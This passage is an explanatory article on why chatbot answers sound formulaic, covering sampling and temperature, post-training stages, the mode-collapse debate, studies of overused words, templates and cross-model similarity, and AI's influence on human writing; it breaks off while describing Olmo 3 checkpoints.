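# Why chatbot answers sound formulaic: repeated phrasing, even tone, personas and simulated empathy

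## How a chat model comes to have a voice

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text to make a base model, which will continue any document it receives. They then train it further to answer users as an assistant, and the result is a chat model. Many people find that chat models write in a recognisable way. The models repeat the same words and sentence patterns, hardly change their tone from one subject to the next, and express sympathy in set phrases. Researchers have measured some of these habits and traced part of them to particular stages of training.

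In October 2026, Mikah Sargent, host of the podcast *Hands-On AI*, asked ChatGPT five times to write a short text to his friend Sam cancelling dinner that night. He used the same model (GPT-6) and thinking setting each time, and made each request in a new temporary chat with personalisation off. According to TWiT.tv's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), a write-up labelled "AI-generated, human-reviewed", all five replies contained an apology. Three included the words "I need to cancel dinner tonight". The other two were identical and included "I won't be able to make dinner tonight". None gave Sam a reason or suggested a particular day to reschedule.

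Someone might dislike these messages for any of three reasons. The phrasing repeats, so asking again produces much the same sentence. The tone is even, and would suit a dentist's receptionist as well as an old friend. The feeling seems simulated, since the model wrote an apology without knowing whether Sargent regretted anything. Counting words across many answers can settle whether the phrasing repeats. Judging the tone requires comparing answers to very different situations, such as a bereavement and a broken printer. Neither method reveals much about simulated feeling, which depends on what a supportive reply does for its reader and on what, if anything, lies behind the words.

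Sargent also asked for the capital of Australia five times and got Canberra every time. That isn't a problem, because repetition is a fault only when several different answers would have been equally good.

### Probabilities, sampling and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those odds and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer *y* of N tokens, given a prompt *x*, is therefore a product:

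P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_N−1)

Each factor depends on everything before it, so early choices affect the rest of the message. If a message to Sam opens with an apology, many ways of finishing it become unlikely.

Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more or less random. The software divides every score *z* by the temperature *T* before converting the scores:

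pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG*, part of the database company's online training material, three candidate words compete for the next position:

| Temperature | spaceman | toy | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

A higher temperature improves the odds of the less likely words but never changes the order in which words rank, because it divides every score by the same number. The programming site Real Python points out that even a temperature of zero does not make the output perfectly reproducible.

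Raising the temperature works poorly against repetition in chat models, because their probabilities are often so lopsided that flattening them a little makes hardly any difference. If one token has a probability of 99% and the only alternative has 1%, the first still has about 91% at temperature 2. A high temperature also raises the probability of the many thousands of tokens in a real vocabulary that would be nonsense at that point.

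*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this lopsidedness with a "branching factor", the exponential of the average entropy per token. This is the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty, so a fair die has a branching factor of six. In Meta's Llama models, post-training (all the training that turns a base model into a chat model) divided the branching factor by two to five overall. At the start of an answer, it could fall from about 12 to 1.2.

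Loosening the sampling settings on a set of science and mathematics questions hurt the base version of Llama-3-70B much more than the chat version. When the temperature was raised from 0.6 to 1.0 and the cut-off on unlikely tokens was removed, the base version's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the chat version's fell from 78.5% to 75.9%. These are older models, and accuracy on exam questions doesn't measure variety of style, but a sampler can only pick from the options that the model's probabilities leave open.

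Some current models no longer let developers change the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that setting it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any value except 1.0 on models later than Claude Opus 4.6.

### From base model to chat model

A base model has no single voice because it continues each text in that text's own style, whether it is a legal brief or a forum quarrel. A chat model's steadier voice comes from post-training, which takes up a fairly small part of the total training time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training sequence for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger version took about 56 days to train, roughly 47 for the base model and 9 for post-training. Those 9 days include repeated runs to find good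 settings.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes in its definition, the objective is still next-token prediction. Only the training text is different. The model learns from these examples to follow instructions and to lay out a reply the way an assistant would.

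Preference training uses pairs of answers in which a person or a judge model has marked one as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgments, then train the chat model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs. Both methods make the chat model more likely to produce what the raters preferred, which can include familiar wording.

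A further stage applies reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable answers. A fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests, replaces the reward model. The rule rewards correct results and does not directly score style. The Olmo 3 team extended this stage to general chat, where no simple rule can decide which reply is right.

Developers order the training stages differently. Among the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO and had an added final alignment stage, and one variant of Olmo 3 skipped SFT. A finding about the effects of preference training in one model family may therefore not hold in another. Some base models have also already been trained on assistant-style text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instruction data and worked reasoning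 into the later part of base training, so a comparison between their base and chat models could understate how much such text shaped the final voice.

After training, a system prompt can also shape a chat model's voice. This is text that a developer or company places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. It is part of *x* in the formula above and doesn't change the model itself. It can set the length and tone of replies or tell the model to speak as a particular character, though models follow such persona instructions with uneven success. Sargent's temporary chats excluded his saved memories and custom instructions, but not any instructions supplied by OpenAI. When nobody has requested a character, a chat model uses its default persona, the courteous and helpful assistant that most complaints are about.

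### The 2022 discussion of mode collapse

Users noticed the narrowing before most of them had used a chatbot. In November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a researcher who writes as janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse* for Conjecture, an AI safety company. The term "mode collapse" came from a well-known fault in an earlier kind of generative network. Many papers still use it for the loss of variety among a model's answers to the same prompt, which is more plainly called diversity collapse.

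The post compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Janus repeatedly asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?" and kept getting the same reply, that there is no one answer to this question. The probability of individual tokens was often above 99%. "Are AIs real?" got almost the same reply. When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent.

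Janus also tried editing an answer halfway through and letting the model continue. One edit inserted the claim that some people believe in bugs because they naively take shadows for substance. The model's next words fit the inserted text, but it then returned to its original last sentence, word for word, which left the matter up to the individual. Simply lowering the temperature would not obviously produce that. Some variety remained, though. When the prompt imitated a Python program printing a random number, text-davinci-002's outputs were spread more evenly than davinci's.

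Some narrowing is deliberate, unlike the bias towards 97. If a claim is 80% likely to be true, a base model might answer "yes" in four samples out of five and "no" in the fifth, whereas an assistant should answer "probably" every time.

The post's original title wrongly blamed RLHF. Several sources told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and a correction appeared at the top of the post and separately as *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. A comment there reports OpenAI's later account that it had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account and adds that the successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF. So the best-known early case of collapse came from a model that had learned by imitating good answers.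 RLHF may still have shaped some of the highly rated outputs, since they came from a mix of earlier models.

A follow-up in March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that text-davinci-003 did not fixate on 97. It attributed this to the KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from moving away from its starting distribution. RLHF normally includes this penalty, while ordinary fine-tuning often doesn't.

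One commenter disagreed, having spent hours generating poetry with both models and found text-davinci-003's output far less varied. The commenter suspected that the follow-up had measured the wrong thing, and cited an anecdote from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. Staff there had accidentally over-trained a model to produce positive sentiment, and its stories ended at a wedding party whatever opening they gave it. Such stories might look as unpredictable as any others token by token, even though they all end the same way.

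*Generative AI mode collapse* observes that each answer tends to look polished on its own, and that the loss of variety becomes visible only across many answers. This is partly why the problem was slow to get attention. By the time it did, users were already calling the style "ChatGPTese". Researchers studied the cause more systematically in 2024, when *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* set out to measure how each step of training changes a model's diversity.

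### Repetition, similarity and templates

"Formulaic" can refer to at least three patterns, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Intra-model repetition is similarity among one model's answers to the same prompt, while inter-model similarity is similarity among different models' answers to the same prompt. This distinction follows *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which tested for both using real users' open-ended requests. The third pattern is the template, a fixed order of phrases or functions that many answers share, even when the words differ.

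Repetition within one model is different from overlap between models. If ten models each used the same metaphor for time in every answer, but a different one from the other nine, a reader who consulted all ten would still see plenty of variety. That reader would gain nothing by switching models if all ten drew evenly from the same list of twenty metaphors, even though none would be especially repetitive. Jiang and colleagues found a case of overlap when two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help. The match is less surprising than one between rival companies' models would be, because the two belong to the same family.

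Finding templates takes another kind of comparison, between answers to different prompts. janus noticed that the replies about bugs and about AIs had nearly the same construction only by setting them side by side. A test that looks at one prompt at a time can miss this.

For all three patterns, it also matters how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of them. They point out that the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so the figure could reflect a collapse in variety or a faithful copy of what people write. Microsoft's *Echoes in GenAI generations* describes research comparing stories by models and people, in which the models' narratives varied little while a human-written one was usually unique.

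A text cancelling dinner is much shorter than a story, and with no reason or new date to include, there are few sensible ways to word it. Texts written by five people might well have overlapped too. Sargent's experiment is evidence of repetition within one model, on one prompt. It doesn't show whether Claude would have sent Sam the same message, or whether GPT-6 would structure a refusal to a wedding invitation in the same way.

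## What is repeated, within one model and across models

Showing that models overuse a phrase requires counting how often models write it and how often people write it in the same kind of text. The second count is usually harder to get. Researchers have compared models with people and with other models, on units ranging from single words to whole answers. The choice of unit matters because two models can express the same idea in almost entirely different words.

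### Overused words

A fair comparison needs model and human text on the same subject and in the same genre. For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) collected 12,000 English texts by people, including podcast transcripts, television scripts, news and academic papers, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave six models the first passage and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. The author's own second passage was the human baseline. After discarding refusals and other unusable outputs, they had 8,290 texts with a continuation from every model.

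GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times. It used certain obscenities at less than a hundredth of the human rate. Multiples like these can mislead when a word is rare. The base version of Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because a single output repeated it 308 times. The share of outputs containing a word is a better guide to what readers notice, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's outputs. Such words are unremarkable in fiction, but they stand out because GPT-4o also used them in academic prose and news reports. The base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to people's vocabulary than the chat versions did.

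Some repeated phrases are too ordinary to notice in a single answer. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counts four-word sequences and finds "one of the most" 2,787 times in model-written text, compared with 870 times in a large human corpus.

The best-known chatbot words have become less common in newer models. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human-written articles with 90,000 by nine models on the same topics to find "tells", words and phrases that are disproportionately frequent in a model's text. The average strength of 11 well-known tells, including "delve" and "landscape", fell by 21% to 50% across model families. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. Druck works for Graphite, a marketing firm that sells search optimisation and so has a commercial interest in the subject, though it has published its data.

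Other tells replaced them. Druck found about 3,700 in Astra's articles, slightly more than in those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45% of the tells found in the two models were common to both, so a list of suspicious words will need updating after the next release. Sol wrote "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra wrote "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Most tells (65%) belonged to a single model family, such as "single most" in Claude Opus 5 and "furthermore" in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

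### "Not X but Y"

Some habits don't depend on any particular word. One is the sentence that denies something in order to replace it with something grander, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." The example comes from Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, which takes its title from the classical term for going back to correct what one has just said. Boggia counted three forms: "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y", and the version split across two sentences. The Epanorthosis Index for a genre *g* is

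EI_g = D_g / H_g

where D_g is the number of these constructions per 10,000 words of model text and H_g is the number per 10,000 words of human text in the same genre. An index of 1 means that the models match people. The models were three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), writing from prompts that never mentioned a rhetorical figure.

| Genre | People | Claude models | Index | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
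| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

In speeches, the models used the figure at about twice the human rate. The two larger models, Sonnet (37) and Opus (46), accounted for all of the excess, while Haiku was at 15. In informal answers, the setting closest to an ordinary chat, the models hardly used it at all, and far less than people did on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. On these numbers, Claude's overuse of the figure depends on register.

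These results are uncertain, though. The oratory result comes from 17 passages of model text and 19 of human text, each a few hundred words long. The human speeches are by Lincoln, Jefferson and Theodore Roosevelt, among others, so some of the gap could reflect changes in public speaking since their time. Boggia also ran seven tests at once, which raises the chance that one will look significant by luck. Boggia calls the oratory and informal results suggestive, and neither comes near the p-value of below about 0.007 that a simple correction would require.

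The detector may also overcount the figure in human text. Two annotators checked an Italian version by hand and found that 82% of its hits in model text were real examples, compared with only 17% in human text. The rest were ordinary uses of "not" and "but". If the English version errs in the same way, the human rates in the table are too high. The models' excess in oratory would then be larger than the table shows, and their shortfall in informal answers would be smaller.

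Druck counted a wider range of phrases than Boggia, including "rather than" and "not just", and found this kind of corrective framing in GPT-6 Astra's articles at 12 times the human rate. Claude Opus 5 used the pattern "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as people. That pattern falls outside Boggia's three forms, so a count of "not X but Y" alone would miss it. The two sources differ in models, genres and definitions, which is probably why Boggia found nothing unusual in journalism. In both, the construction remained frequent in some 2026 models while "delve" was fading.

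### Grammar and syntactic templates

Reinhart and colleagues also measured grammar in their paired passages, using 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber devised to tell genres apart. GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times the human rate, and passives with no named agent at about half the human rate. The chat versions of Llama 3 had a similarly dense, noun-heavy style, but the base versions stayed close to human rates.

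Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier on these features to identify which of seven sources, one human and six models, had produced a passage. It was right 66% of the time, against 14% for guessing, and most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model. It mistook only 4.2% of the model texts for human writing. The models remained distinguishable even though each had just received 500 words of the style it was supposed to continue. These differences don't carry over well to other settings, however. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers tried simpler classifiers, each trained to separate human writing from one model's, on scientific abstracts by the older GPT-3.5.

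Unlike grammatical features, which describe a text in general, a syntactic template is a specific sequence of parts of speech that recurs. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced every word in a corpus with its part-of-speech tag and searched for recurring sequences of four to eight tags. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" use almost entirely different words but have the same template: article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

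They used three measures. The first, the template rate, is the share of texts that contain at least one template. Longer texts are more likely to contain one, so the second measure divides the number of templates by the number of words. The third is a compression ratio, the size of the whole sequence of tags divided by its size after compression with a standard program. Repetitive sequences compress further, so a higher ratio means less variety.

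When OLMo-7B, an early open model from the Allen Institute for AI, summarised film reviews, about 97% of its summaries contained at least one six-tag template. Changing the temperature or the cut-off on unlikely tokens moved that figure by only about one percentage point. In open-ended text the rate was about 74%. Shaib and colleagues found more templates in the models' text than in human-written references for each task they tested. The models were writing new sentences with very common grammatical patterns. Of the models' templates, 76% appeared in training data, compared with 35% of those in human text.

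It is less clear how much readers mind repetition. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop", the popular word for poor AI-generated text. Seven mentioned repetition and two mentioned templates. Three professional copy editors then marked up news articles and short answers. They tended to highlight the same passages, but their agreement on which texts were slop overall was close to chance. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can look too low when a label is uncommon, but a measure that allows for this was still only 0.07 to 0.21. The editors applied the label for structural faults, which covers repetition and templates, to about three quarters of the texts, with little agreement on which ones. A high template count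 is therefore a poor guide to whether a given reader will dislike a text.

### Openings and closings

Poems make repeated openings easy to count. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, had 16 open models write more than 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. They used about 70,000 different prompts, so no single wording could explain the results. Mistral's Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models began 7.9% of theirs with "in the hush". Nearly all the most frequent openings appeared in at least two model families. The exceptions came from Google's Gemma 3 and often mentioned dust motes.

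The poems' vocabulary was also partly shared across models and partly specific to one model family. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. "Plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of the poems by Gemma 3 models but in no more than 2% of any other model's. When each word was counted once per poem, the most frequent 1% of content words made up 46.3% to 61.5% of all occurrences in the models' poems, against 24.9% in human poems from the Poetry Foundation. The human collection has only 1,442 poems, all by published poets. It also has a smaller vocabulary, so its top 1% contains fewer words, which would by itself widen the gap.

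In ordinary chat answers, stock openings and closings are mostly a trait of the individual model. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models on 279 open-ended requests and measured how much two answers differed in their use of an opening template, with 0 meaning no difference. The average was 0.068 for two answers from the same model and 0.324 for answers from different models, while two answers picked at random from the whole collection scored only slightly more, at 0.357. Someone who uses one chatbot every day will repeatedly see answers start the same way, and could avoid this by switching to another. Neither this comparison nor the one on poems measured how often people reuse their own openings.

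### The Artificial Hivemind

Counts of words and templates miss answers that make the same point in different language. To catch those, Jiang and colleagues used sentence embeddings in their study of the "Artificial Hivemind". An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts with lists **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

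sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

The team collected 50 answers to each of 100 requests from each of 25 models, at a temperature of 1.0. They averaged the similarity over all pairs of answers that a model gave to the same request. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in different countries, scored 0.81. Both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. For comparison, answers paired at random from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

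The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted all 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional chart and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that description. A two-dimensional chart of embeddings discards most of the information. When they repeated the analysis with their own newer models and 12 topics, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, and one clustering method applied to a much fuller version of the data found 22 to 41 clusters per topic. They also had a language model read each answer and label what the answer compared time to, without using embeddings. In the answers Jiang's team had shared with them, which came from 43 open models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

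This correction doesn't make the models look more varied, since one dominant metaphor is less variety than two clusters would be. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute the concentration, because the river also dominated their own newer answers. The other metaphors each appeared rarely, and many of them came from answers that listed several. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, the river's share rose from 80.5% to 85.1%. But time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics, so the example overstates how narrow the models are in general.

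Their objection to the baseline is more serious. The random pairs that scored 0.1 to 0.2 were answers to different requests, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what extra oxygen would do to the atmosphere. Compared with those, any two sensible answers to the same question will look alike, whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, so a score that high doesn't prove that two answers share an idea.

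Some of the effect remains under this stricter test. Jiang's team had reported that 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. In a revised version of their paper, they describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Both teams lack a set of human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few through a crowdsourcing service but left them out because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

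### One-word answers

One-word answers can be compared without embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave models prompts such as "Name a tree" or "Pick a word" and counted exact matches. The census began in July 2026 with 44 models and 31 prompts, and by October it covered 105 models and 96 prompts, with eight runs of each. The models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to pick any word, and "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree. Models that didn't give the most common answer tended to give the same second choice. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

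How common a word is in general use doesn't explain this. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that the models picked.

Parikh's census can be roughly compared with a set of norms from about 2004, which records the items American undergraduates named first when asked to list members of a category. In the 20 categories that the two sources share, the most popular answer made up, on average, 69% of the models' responses and 36% of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. Among the students, 31% named "oak" as their first tree. The comparison is inexact because the students were making lists, while the models were giving one answer. Pooling eight answers from each model could also distort the comparison, but giving each model one vote hardly changed the result. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer then accounted for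 75% of models and 34% of students.

The pattern clearly reversed in one category. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named their own, while the models spread their answers across Japan, France, Canada and others. People's circumstances push them towards different answers or, as in this case, towards the same one. Students from many countries would presumably have given more varied answers.

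The census supports a narrower version of the Hivemind claim. When a request has many valid answers and one obvious example, models from different companies converge on that example far more than people do. The census doesn't show how those models would phrase a paragraph on oak trees.

### Separating content from form

Comparing two texts by their embeddings gives a single similarity score, and Qiu and colleagues tested what that score misses. Annotators rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings for meaning, while a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.606. For form, the correlation with embedding similarity was 0.140, too weak to distinguish from chance. People judged form largely by features such as lists, headings and length, which embeddings barely capture.

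The researchers then measured differences between answers in 25 separate ways, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. To put all 25 on one scale they defined a normalised similarity:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

D_intra is the average distance between two answers by the same model to the same prompt, and D_inter is the average distance between answers by different models to the same prompt. D_random is the distance between answers paired at random across all prompts and models. N is (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra), so it is 1 if different models' answers to a prompt are as close as the same model's answers, and 0 if they are no closer than random pairs. For embeddings, N is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.905.

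| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| Overlap in wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
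| Opening template | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Closing template | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Embeddings gave the highest N of all 25 measures, so studies that rely on them alone will make models look more alike than other measures would. Qiu and colleagues conclude that current models say similar things in different words. They acknowledge that the formula's use of random pairs as an upper limit works poorly for habits that don't depend on the prompt, such as opening every answer in the same way. They therefore treat N as a ranking and report the raw distances next to it.

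N can also fall either because models have grown apart or because each has become more repetitive. The researchers therefore tracked the two distances separately in 15 open models, one release a year from each of five families between 2024 and 2026. Distances within a model changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and shrank on 17 of those, so individual models became more repetitive overall. Distances between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of those, so the models did not become more alike overall.

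A different measure could have reversed that conclusion. The embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, which alone would suggest that they were converging, but the distance in meaning measured sentence by sentence rose by 9.6%. Models also became more alike in their use of lists, where the distance fell by 39.8%, and much less alike in how they ended answers, where it rose by 169%. These were fairly small open models whose sizes varied from year to year, so the trend may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

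Parikh's data, which include many of those commercial systems, show no single direction either. One-word answers moved towards the common choice over successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen. Claude's did the same until its fifth generation, when several models moved away again. When Parikh compared only models of a similar tier, the overall trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

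### The human baseline is moving

The suspect answers that Schaeffer and colleagues discarded are a small example of a larger problem. Each of these comparisons with people assumes that human writing stays the same while the models change, but human writing has changed since late 2022.

The web is no longer a clean sample of human prose. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing in one in ten of 10,000 webpages sampled in July 2026. ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing* gives the figure for new pages as one in three. It also reports Pew's counts of particular features, in which em dashes have roughly doubled since early 2023, Oxford commas are up 63%, and "delve", "interplay" and "testament" have more than doubled. Pew's detector can misjudge individual pages.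 People also use all of these features, so the counts can't separate pages that a model wrote from pages by people who have picked up a model's habits.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) examined variety between texts rather than single words. It scored the complexity of Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards, and tracked how much the scores varied from text to text each month. The variation declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. The share of texts that a detector attributed to AI also helped predict later changes in variation for the stories and abstracts, but not for news, perhaps because editors already impose a house style. Timing alone can't establish the cause of the decline. The abstracts were already growing more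 uniform before ChatGPT's release, although the decline in variation became steeper afterwards.

An experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence of one mechanism. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. Variation in complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the collection of texts. The meaning seemed to stay the same, since 87% of the polished texts scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original. However, that score comes from whole-text embeddings, which Qiu and colleagues found to be only a rough match for people's judgments of meaning. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, reports that software was on average six percentage points less accurate at identifying authors' characteristics from the polished versions.

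The first person becomes less common when models help write or edit text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds that essays written with a model's help contain 50% fewer pronouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even when told to make minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. People revising an essay usually changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

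Chatbots' wording also affects how people speak when they aren't using a model. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted talk. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", rose abruptly after its release, compared with a statistical estimate of what would have happened without it. In a separate experiment with 496 people, a short conversation with a chatbot led participants to adopt its words, and the effect outlasted a distracting task. The experiment shows that individuals can pick up words this way, which strengthens the case that ChatGPT contributed to the change in the podcasts.

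Researchers can avoid contaminated text by using an older baseline, but then they compare today's models with undergraduates from 2004 or with Lincoln. With a current baseline, a model's ratio for "delve" will fall if people start saying "delve" more, even if the model hasn't changed. Graphite put GPT-6 Astra's use of em dashes at 88% below the human rate from before ChatGPT. If the baseline had twice as many em dashes, roughly the change Pew found on the web, the same articles would be 94% below it.

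## Which stage of training narrows the answers

Chat models give less varied answers than the base models they come from, and for several years the usual explanation was preference training, especially RLHF. An early example, text-davinci-002, fitted this explanation badly because OpenAI had trained it by supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF. A controlled study soon gave the explanation better support.

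In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used SFT to train one version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, and SFT followed by RLHF to train another. Each version generated 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF version's summaries of a given post were much more alike, both in their word sequences and in their meaning as measured by embeddings. The two versions hardly differed on a third measure, based on contradictions between summaries.

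They also compared summaries of different posts to look for a style that persisted whatever the input. RLHF reduced variety here too, but only slightly. Using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries did not reduce measured variety in wording or meaning, so the reward model's preferences alone can't explain the drop.

These results are weaker evidence about chatbots than later citations suggest. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT but not with the base model, so they could not show how much variety SFT had already removed. Their first tests on models trained to follow general instructions found no meaningful difference, perhaps because their measures suited short texts better than long answers. A stronger KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to its SFT version, made the summaries of each post even less varied.

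*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of single-token predictions and on the variety of whole outputs. Which stage narrows the answers more could therefore depend on how variety is measured.

Outsiders could learn little more about this question from commercial models. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell what data its models had learned from, and suggested training models by several methods on known data instead. Open training pipelines now allow something close to this. The Allen Institute for AI publishes Olmo 3's training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage of training, so researchers can sample answers from every checkpoint and see at which stage they become less varied.

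### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters. The checkpoints belong to three lineages that share a base model:

- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data consists of about 2.3 million worked examples by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
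- Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT data has about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three versions of GPT.
- RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO, and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

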